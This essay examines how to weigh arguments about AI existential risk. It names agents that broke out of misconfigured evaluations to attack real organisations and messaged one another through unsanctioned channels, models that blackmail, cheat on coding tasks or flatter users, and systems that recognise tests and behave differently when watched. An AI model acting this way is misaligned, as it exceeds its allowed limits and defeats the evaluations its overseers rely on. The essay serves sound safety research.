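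Finally, some premises depend on a definition or a value judgement. Grace finds "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" vague, though she suspects that people could make them precise without damaging the argument. The phrase "about as bad as an empty universe" also requires a judgement about what is good. Humans disagree about values, and Grace thinks that even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. If so, human values cover a range, and a system whose values fell within it might be no worse than a future run by other people. Somebody could know *d* exactly and still not know whether it was small enough, since that depends partly on how bad it would be for somebody else's values to prevail. One can check such a premise by stating the definition or judgement openly, defending it, and seeing whether the other premises are still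 plausible under it.

A single premise often needs more than one kind of check. Before anyone can look for harmful goals in a system, they have to decide what counts as a harmful goal. "Very capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours" also needs a definition, as well as a forecast about systems that don't exist, and that forecast may rest on claims about hidden states of existing systems. It helps to split such a premise until each part allows one kind of check. Grace concludes that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction for existential risk to be a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. That seems right for a case with so many unmeasured quantities.

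### Could a model test the extinction argument?

If it's too early or too dangerous to test a claim on real systems, researchers might hope to test it on a mathematical model. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain. They take no position on whether the risk is real, but note that nobody should test it by experiment unless they are already confident there is no danger.

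Their method starts from a story told at greater length in *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?* (Kovarik and Mattsson, 2024). Alice aims a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They can evaluate Bob's argument without an accurate model of the solar system, and a flat diagram may be enough. But they can't use a model in which the Moon stands still, because Bob's argument is about the Moon's motion. Even if Bob's argument turned out to be wrong, the rocket might still miss for another reason, such as an explosion.

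The claim that Kovarik and colleagues examine is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call it a version of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They set out an argument for it in four steps and derive a requirement from each:

| Step in the argument | What the model must allow | A model that fails |
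|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms. | Such ideas can't be basic elements of the model. | An agent has two actions, "help" and "harm". |
| A wrongly specified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything. | An online conference venue has many parts, but they are inert. |
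| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their environment. | Some outcomes represent human extinction. | A perfect simulation covers a distant part of the universe with no humans in it. |
| Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough agent, because the world offers ways round them. | The model has at least one way round, such as other agents who respond flexibly, or the ability to make copies. | Somebody builds a model of Earth inside the computer game Minecraft. |

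The example for the last step is a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a human to act for it, build a helper out of its own parts, rub out the chalk, or do something its owners never thought of. A model needs to allow at least one of these strategies.

Kovarik and colleagues add that someone must have designed or chosen the model to represent its subject reasonably accurately. The rules of chess are a good model of chess, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. For rigorous theory, an outstanding team of experts should also be able to find, for each goal, a strategy they can prove is nearly the best, which is possible in some forms of poker but not in the real world.

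Each requirement seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Experiments might require building more and more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI-caused extinction might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

Their argument supports the conclusion that the risk might be invisible, but it doesn't show that the risk *is* invisible. Their examples make a good case that none of the requirements is redundant. The examples don't prove that a model meeting all the requirements would be impossible to analyse, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. They also accept that a model nobody can solve could still be useful for experiments. Researchers could put fairly weak agents into a rich simulation and watch whether the agents got round restrictions. The results wouldn't settle what an arbitrarily powerful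 agent would do, but they would provide some evidence.

Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might divide the question into independent parts and study each with a simpler model. This works only if the answers can be combined. Suppose one study finds that agents with badly specified goals disrupt an unrestricted environment, and another finds that restrictions hold against agents with no reason to break them. Neither study has examined the case that matters, in which an agent has a reason to break the restrictions it faces.

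The paper's more secure lesson is that an agent's behavior in a simple model is weak evidence about AI risk, whether it behaves well or badly. Kovarik and Mattsson say that basically all the formal models the field has historically considered leave out things that the arguments for AI risk rely on. And even if someone proved that extreme pursuit of almost any goal leads to extinction, the claim that anyone will build a system capable of such pursuit would remain a forecast.

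### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

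They ask for a theory with support from existing systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only predictions are about future superintelligent systems. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to anticipate today's language models and then insisting that each new piece of evidence had been compatible with their theory all along.

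"Unfalsifiable" here can mean that a theory makes no predictions, that it makes predictions only about the final outcome, or that it makes the same predictions as its rivals.

The theory does make predictions, despite the complaint that it makes none. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligent system by current methods and humanity flourished alongside it for centuries. Barnett and colleagues name a prediction that can be tested sooner. They say the theory "would most naturally predict" that AI systems plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use these systems every day in unfamiliar situations and rarely if ever catch one doing so. If the theory does predict plotting, it is falsifiable, and the lack of plotting counts against it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory's defenders refuse to accept this result, but that would be a criticism of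 the defenders rather than the theory.

The theory's distinctive predictions are mostly about what happens once AI is strong enough to kill everyone. The book's explanation is that engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that no existing system could survive without humans or take over, so a system that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing. On this view, the lack of plots so far is what we should expect.

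People can sometimes predict where something will end up without knowing how it will get there. They can't predict the path of a marble dropped into a bowl, but they are confident that it will come to rest at the bottom because they understand gravity and have seen a lot of bowls. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so a prediction about it can be no more credible than the theory behind it. A logical argument about the future still needs evidence for its premises about the world, such as the premise that current training methods produce alien preferences. One commenter on a copy of the Barnett essay on the Effective Altruism Forum overlooks this in calling it silly to answer such an argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence.

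Researchers can test part of the theory behind that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but also left them with a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so developers should mostly get what they train for. The same commenter objects that developers control those adjustments through a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA. Neither analogy settles much, but researchers can measure how well training in one set of situations predicts a system's behaviour in others, and both sides should care about the result.

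The complaint about shared predictions is the most serious, and it applies to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its developers repeatedly trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. They're right that a mere possibility is no reason for belief. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a great deal about people, and nobody has repeatedly trained him to seem friendly, as developers did with the chatbot.

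If a system with good goals and one that merely acts as if it had them would both be friendly at this stage, then friendliness doesn't favour either hypothesis. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. Barnett and colleagues forecast that developers will keep AI safe by finding and fixing faults in successive versions, as manufacturers did with cars and planes. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that improvement, because they expect the trouble to come later.

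In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively, and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, the absence of such cases would have counted against the theory, at least slightly. They can reasonably treat everyday good behaviour as only weak evidence against the theory, but they can't dismiss it entirely unless the theory and its rivals predict exactly the same amount of it. Barnett and colleagues think the listed cases are rare and distinctly human. S.K. replies that some quirks, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals, are hardly human, and that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, since humans have committed genocide.

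The philosopher J. D. Norton warns in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* against replacing the complicated relations between evidence and theory with one easy test. His warning applies to this dispute, where it is more useful to ask which observation would be more likely if one side were right than if the other were, and when anyone could make that observation.

### The incidents of summer 2026

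Several events in the summer of 2026 look like such observations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

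METR said that the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured, but that is a claim about the tests and isn't enough to establish what the models were trying to do.

Someone who blames misconfigured tests can say that testers told agents to break into computers and then failed to isolate the exercise from outside systems. An agent that mistook an outside system for part of the exercise was doing its assigned task on the wrong target, and the remedy is a better barrier. Someone who blames misaligned goals can answer that a faulty barrier explains only how the agents were able to get out. An agent that cared about what its developers wanted would have stopped to ask whether the target was part of the test, and the developers presumably didn't want it to break into another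 company to study the scorer.

Both readings can be true, since a test can be badly configured and also reveal a bad goal. How much it reveals depends largely on what the agents believed about their targets. Those beliefs are part of the agents' hidden state, so METR's "seemed" is appropriate. Roughly 500 of the OpenAI agents did not join in, and any explanation of what "the system" wanted has to account for them too.

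Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "misaligned". If the word applies to any system whose goals conflict with what its developers intend, then it applies to an agent that knowingly breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored. But that goal is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, and someone who uses "misaligned" for both is equivocating.

The incidents do little to settle the dispute over the book, because both views allowed for trouble of this kind, although neither predicted these particular attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that only partly match what developers want, and agents that go to such lengths over a scorer fit that expectation. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success, among the most plausible future risks. The incidents also don't test the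 prediction that everyone will die. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to learn from such failures and correct them, and people can check that by watching whether the corrections still hold in more capable agents.

The incidents count much more heavily against some ordinary safety premises. A developer who argued that her agents would stay within the limits of a test, or that the test environment would contain them, made a claim that people can check now. Such claims turned out to be false for the systems involved, whatever the reason for the agents' behavior. Someone who cites the same incidents to show that very capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours must also establish why the agents acted as they did, and then give a reason to expect something similar, and worse, in systems that nobody has built.

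## Whether a system's values can be read from its behaviour or its internals

Anyone explaining why the agents broke into Hugging Face has to work out what they wanted. A developer who claims that her system has no harmful goals has to work out what it wants too. People try to do this by watching what a system does or by examining its network. Whether either method could succeed depends partly on what it means for software to want something.

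### What it means to have values

On a dispositional account, to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) names the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus as influential defenders of this view. For Stalnaker, people want something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. A thirsty man who walks to a dry well, believing it has water, still wants water, because the walk would have got him some if his belief had been true.

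A dispositionalist will agree that a system has no harmful goals only if it wouldn't pursue harm in any relevant situation, including situations that have never arisen. Tests of behaviour are the right kind of evidence for this, but they cover only some of the situations. Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to seize a country's power grid just to see what it does. (Some versions of the account also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as disappointment. Safety arguments can leave these out, because a system that seeks power without feeling anything is no less dangerous.)

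Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, think that a desire is a particular state inside a system. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that such a state must carry information, be about something and be able to affect what the system does. A shopping list that sends someone to the dairy aisle is a rough analogy. To verify that a system has no harmful goals in this sense, researchers would have to search the network for states that represent harmful outcomes and drive the system towards them. A system could contain such a state and still behave well for years if it had no opportunity to act on it.

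Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of a third view, interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. People predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win, and an interpretationist holds that if this explains the moves well, the program does want to win. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from Dennett's idea, that the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to language models too freely, even if the resulting stories are coherent. Sometimes the stories are incoherent, as when a model professes different values to different users, and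 there may be no single set of values that explains its behaviour well.

These accounts can imply different conclusions about the same system. Suppose two systems would behave identically in every possible situation. One contains a state that represents its goal and guides its choices, while the other looks up each response in an enormous table. A dispositionalist would say that they have the same values, and an interpretationist would probably agree. A representationalist could deny that the system with the table has any values, even though both systems would pose the same danger to anyone who got in their way.

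The choice of account therefore affects both premises of the running safety argument. The second premise is that a system without harmful goals will not deliberately cause severe harm. If "goals" means dispositions, this premise is close to a truism, and nearly all the doubt is about whether the system has harmful goals. If "goals" means internal representations, inspecting the network might support the claim that it has no harmful ones, but the developer then needs a reason to think that nothing else in the network could cause severe harm. If she finds no such representations and concludes that the system isn't disposed to do harm, she has switched from one meaning of "goals" to the other.

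In practice, developers collect whatever evidence they can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report on whether their unreleased models have the means, motive and opportunity to misbehave. As evidence of motive, it lists logs of misbehaviour, incidents of reward hacking, tests that offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave, and results from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The list is sensible, but a developer who uses it still has to say which claim about values each item supports.

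### What clean tests can support

Testing works best when the trials are independent, drawn at random from real use, and easy to mark as successes or failures. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of real uses, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. For example, 30,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000.

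The "95%" means that if the failure rate were higher than the bound, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester also needs a view about which failure rates were plausible before the trials.

The bound may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If customers make a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 failures a day. To support a rate of 1 in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean trials. A low failure rate also doesn't establish that a system has no harmful goals, because the system might have one it could pursue only in circumstances that come up once in a million uses. A random sample of 30,000 uses would most likely contain no such circumstances.

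Tests are seldom a random sample of real use, but testers can sometimes correct for the difference. If they know that no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, then the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, and 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. But if 2% of real use consists of situations that the tests leave out, the trials put no limit on the failure rate in those situations, and the overall failure rate could be as high as about 2%.

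Both corrections assume that a system would act the same in the same situation whether or not somebody was testing it. That assumption is false if the system shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests of behaviour can establish about such a system. He treats each hypothesis about a system's alignment as a description of how it would act in every possible interaction, and he makes three assumptions:

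- Testers observe the system in only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the system's behaviour depends on signs of testing.
- At least two hypotheses agree about what the system does in every interaction the tests cover but disagree about what it does elsewhere.

The theorem is that no test of this kind can identify which of those two hypotheses is true. The proof starts from the probability of a test record, which depends on what the testers do, what signs of testing are present, and how the system responds. The testers' procedure and the signs are the same on both hypotheses, and by assumption so are the responses. Every possible record is therefore as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. Since the testers have only the record, no method of choosing between the hypotheses can beat guessing.

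Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, guardrails always line the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One version of the agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another also wants to take as few steps as possible, and it takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. He ran each version 100,000 times in each setting:

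| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agent that takes the shortcut did very slightly better in the tests. Its eight failures in 100,000 runs would normally support a 95% upper bound of about 0.014%, but its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way. It too would do well in the tests and badly in use, so seeing an agent fall into the lava wouldn't show that it had a bad goal.

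He wrote the rules for these agents himself, so the simulation doesn't show that a language model could behave the same way. To show that, he trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to produce one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the same announcements, it produced the right label every time. Someone who saw it only in announced evaluations could not have told it apart from a model that always produced the evaluation label.

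The results were much worse when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. Across 2,880 trials, half meant to signal evaluation and half deployment, the model produced the intended label 459 times, or 15.9%. In two thirds of the trials it produced neither label. In the other 960 it produced the evaluation label 959 times, including 501 in trials meant to signal deployment. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how uncertain evaluation results are. But most of the drop came from trials in which the model produced neither label, and the wrong labels suggest that it had learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to recognise a test.

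The demonstration shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model whose behaviour depends on signs of testing. Santos-Grueiro uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple systems, so a system with one policy for tests and another for use would be too complicated to arise. He needed only about 1,500 examples to produce one. That is good evidence that such systems are not hard to create, but weaker evidence that they could arise by accident, because his training examples explicitly taught the model to switch.

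### How much the signs reveal

A system can respond to being tested only through the signs available to it, so its behaviour can't depend on the setting more than those signs allow. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let *I* be the mutual information between the signs and the setting, a measure of how much the signs reveal about whether the system is in a test or in use. Let *V* be the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in the two settings, which is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour. If the two settings are equally likely, then

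*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

with *I* in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If the signs carry 0.02 nats, the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 0.2 between tests and use.

The bound implies that developers can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use, but the resemblance has to be extremely close. Suppose that 30,000 clean tests support a failure rate in tests of 1 in 10,000. If the rate in use could be 0.2 higher, the tests support only the claim that the system fails in no more than about 1 use in 5. Limiting the difference to 1 in 10,000 would require the signs to carry no more than five billionths of a nat. Once they carry more than half a nat, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the failure rate in use.

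A system might recognise every test with certainty and still behave the same way in tests as in use, so none of this implies that its behaviour will differ between the two.

### Is this just underdetermination?

One could object that the theorem only restates ordinary underdetermination in AI terms, and this seems right as a criticism of the proof. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that two hypotheses agree about everything the tests cover. It would work just as well for a system whose behaviour did not depend on signs that it was being tested.

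Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the precedent in the philosophy of science, but replies that statisticians usually assume their method of collecting data doesn't affect the data, whereas here the test itself alters the data. Unlike a planet watched by an astronomer, a system may change its behaviour because somebody is testing it.

This reply identifies why the problem is worse than usual, though it doesn't make the theorem any deeper. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about what a system would do in 1 in 100 real uses. If behaviour doesn't depend on signs of testing, 30,000 random trials will almost certainly expose the disagreement. Hypotheses that survive may still differ, but only about situations that are rare in practice. If behaviour does depend on such signs, the tester could run 30 million trials and still miss a disagreement that affects half of all real uses. The 3/*n* rule therefore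 still works under ordinary underdetermination, but evaluation awareness can make it useless. Monitoring the system in real use would help, because the developer would be observing the setting she cares about, but she can't do that before she releases it.

The theorem also allows prior knowledge to favour one hypothesis over another. A clean test result that is equally probable under both hypotheses doesn't change their relative odds. Someone who had good reason to think, before any tests, that a system was 20 times as likely to behave well everywhere as to behave well only in tests should still think so after a clean result. The reasons might come from how the developer trained the system or how similar systems have behaved in use. We trust the coworker with the homemade cookies for similar reasons. But a developer who relies on prior knowledge should say that her confidence comes from it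 and not from the tests, because a reviewer will want to examine that knowledge.

### Preferences and rationality

The two hypotheses in Santos-Grueiro's theorem make different predictions about real use, so observation could eventually show which is true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a problem that no amount of observation would solve. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what humans want, but its mathematics applies equally to humans trying to learn what an AI system wants.

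In this setup, the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. This complete pattern of behaviour is the agent's policy, π. The observer wants to explain it as the product of a reward function *R*, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

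Any reward function can fit an agent's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the agent's policy π is consistent with the agent wanting anything at all. Suppose a woman walks to the bakery every morning and buys bread. She may want bread and be good at getting it. She may want nothing and walk there out of habit. Or she may want to avoid bread and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would achieve this. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

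Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what the agent wants, at least if the simplest explanation is the one that takes the shortest computer program to state. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. "Wants nothing and acts out of habit" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns a sensible explanation into the backwards one and barely changes its length.

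They also argue that a realistic explanation of human behaviour would be longer than these silly ones, because it would have to describe our biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. This part is a conjecture with supporting arguments, not a theorem. The results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

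People can work out what others want, and they usually agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Similar assumptions are often plausible for AI systems. A system that refuses to help with a bomb could in theory want the bomb to go off and be perfectly incompetent at getting what it wants. But if the same system is good at chess, programming and booking flights, it would be very odd for it to be so incompetent on this one subject. Someone arguing that a system is safe or risky can reasonably rely on a judgement like that, as long as they recognise it as a premise.

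The agent's beliefs raise a similar difficulty. A system that deletes a log file may want to free up disk space, or it may believe the log contains evidence against it and want to destroy that evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can often infer an agent's beliefs from its actions if they know its goals, but that with language models they are often unsure of both. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is also unclear which statement represents its true belief, because the chatbot only produces text. Systems that write and run code may give researchers more evidence, since their actions can contradict what they say.

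Two explanations may always predict the same behaviour, and whether the difference between them matters depends partly on the account of values. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the same researchers, observes that if two scientific theories always make the same predictions, using one rather than the other makes no practical difference to those predictions. A dispositionalist might say much the same about the woman and her bread. By Stalnaker's definition she wants bread, because she is disposed to get it, and the backwards explanation is false. An interpretationist would reject the backwards explanation because it is a bad explanation. But for a representationalist, there is a further fact about which goal the agent's internal states represent.

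That further fact could matter a great deal for AI, because developers keep improving their systems. Suppose one system has a harmful goal but is too confused to pursue it, while another has a harmless goal and pursues it well. The two might behave identically today, but if developers made both better planners, only the first would become dangerous.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

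Evaluation awareness can distort a test only if the system can tell tests from real use, at least imperfectly, and behaves differently as a result. Researchers have measured how well systems can tell the two apart more thoroughly than how much this changes their behaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them, using the few questions that best brought out each model's ability. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

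The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of three companies' series, the newest model did best:

- Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89.
- OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83.
- Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

Four models with publicly available weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. The two studies used different transcripts, so the change from 0.83 to 0.89 is not good evidence of a trend. The rise within each company's series is better evidence, though each series has only two or three models.

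The scores depend on how researchers collect the transcripts. In a separate comparison, all six models rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with the other models. The choice of model in the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and ideally it would account for none. The real conversations also came from public sources, which may not resemble what any company's customers send.

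Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but they acknowledge that neither they nor anyone before them has tested that assumption. It is an awkward assumption to rely on when testing whether a model can be trusted.

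Even with these doubts, the scores are too high for Santos-Grueiro's bound to be of much use. A model can reach an AUROC of 0.89 only if the transcripts reveal enough about the setting that √(2*I*) is at least 0.53, and the bound then allows behaviour to differ by at least that much. The comparison is rough, because the models in the study read whole transcripts, while a system in a test has to act before the transcript is complete.

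The models also often mistook real conversations for tests. In the comparison of six models, the average rating for real conversations was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means "test", although the questions themselves may have prompted the suspicion. If a system behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in half of its real conversations, some of its good behaviour in tests will carry over into real use.

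Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that this may happen if the model takes its surroundings for a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Bad behaviour in a test can therefore mislead people about a model's values as easily as good behaviour can, and anyone who cites it in a risk argument has to address this possibility.

### What interpretability adds

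If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour from a system in tests but different internal processes, researchers may be able to choose between them by examining the system's internals. Santos-Grueiro recommends this but doesn't claim that current methods can guarantee anything.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the most ambitious version of the idea, "thought logging", in which a program would record an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar states over time. A complete log would come close to settling a premise about the system's values. Chalmers thinks a complete log may be impossible, because a system may have infinitely many such states, and he describes even a partial log as a difficult research programme. Nobody can log such states in humans except piecemeal, relying mostly on behaviour.

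For now, researchers often rely on probes, which are small, separate programs that learn to predict some property from the activity inside a network. To check whether a model represents truth, for example, they might show it "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activity in one of its layers, and label that activity "true". After training the probe on enough labelled examples, they test it on new sentences. If it does well, they conclude that the model represents whether sentences are true.

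Friedman and Duede describe how easily researchers can wrongly conclude that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes did better, but researchers disagree about whether a model represents truth in one way or in two. A probe might also detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

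Probing for harmful goals is even harder than probing for truth. Researchers can label sentences about geography as true or false because they know the facts. To train a probe for harmful goals in the same way, they would need systems they knew had such goals and systems they knew didn't. They can create some examples by making models misaligned on purpose, but a probe that works on those may not work on a model whose goals arose in some other way.

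Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), ask whether language models have both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans, but "perfect internal access" to the models. Friedman and Duede doubt that this access is enough. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, as a lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe could easily find the same thing in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to see what happens in different circumstances, for instance by asking the lawyer whether she would let the client look after her children.

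The same seems true of goals. A system may represent "finish the task" because that is its ultimate goal, or because finishing tasks is currently the best way to achieve a different one. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether the representation still guides the system when finishing the task no longer serves the other goal. Interpretability can therefore help to explain behaviour, but it can't replace observing behaviour in a wide range of circumstances.

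Evidence from a model's internals has been most convincing where researchers altered the network as well as reading from it. Li and colleagues cite several groups that located a model's internal representation of being tested, altered it, and found that the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is direct evidence that some models behave differently when they represent the situation as a test. It also gives developers a way to check whether a good test result depends on the model recognising the test. The method doesn't reveal a model's values, and outsiders can't use it on models whose internals are kept private.

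### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text sometimes contains information that their behaviour doesn't show. If a system deletes a log file after writing that the disk is nearly full, an innocent explanation becomes more likely. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour.

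Chains of thought have also provided some of the clearest evidence that models notice tests. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about whether it was in an evaluation in up to a third of one set of runs. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The percentages alone don't show whether the model became better at recognising tests or more inclined to mention them.

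A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is much weaker evidence about whether the model knows it is being tested. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. A model's written reasoning may also omit or misstate what led to its answer. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore better evidence of a harmful goal than an innocent one is of a harmless goal. It still isn't conclusive, since a model may write about a harmful plan because it is only considering it, or because its instructions describe a fictional villain.

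How much anyone can learn this way also varies between models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reduced monitorability, meaning that people are less able to tell what it is doing by reading its reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that a checking method that worked on one model will work as well on its successor. An innocent chain of thought from a less monitorable model should also count for less, though reduced monitorability isn't evidence that Astra has harmful goals.

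## How far a clean alignment audit should change belief

An alignment audit is an organised search for signs that a system is misaligned, using tests of its behaviour, inspection of its internals or both. The audit is clean if the investigators find no such signs. A clean audit can't prove that the system has no misaligned goals, but it can be evidence of this, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong that evidence is.

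### Bayes' rule

Suppose that 5% of systems like the one under audit have misaligned goals. Suppose also that investigators detect such goals in 90% of the systems that have them, and wrongly report them in 10% of the systems that don't. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 have misaligned goals, and the audit misses 5 of them. Of the other 950, 95 are wrongly flagged and 855 pass. So 5 of the 860 systems that pass have misaligned goals, and a clean audit should lower the probability of misaligned goals from 5% to about 0.6%.

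The 5% is the prior probability, the probability that a system has misaligned goals before anyone sees the result of the audit. If the prior is *p*, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit, if the prior is 5% | Probability after a clean audit, if the prior is 30% |
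|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% | 30% |

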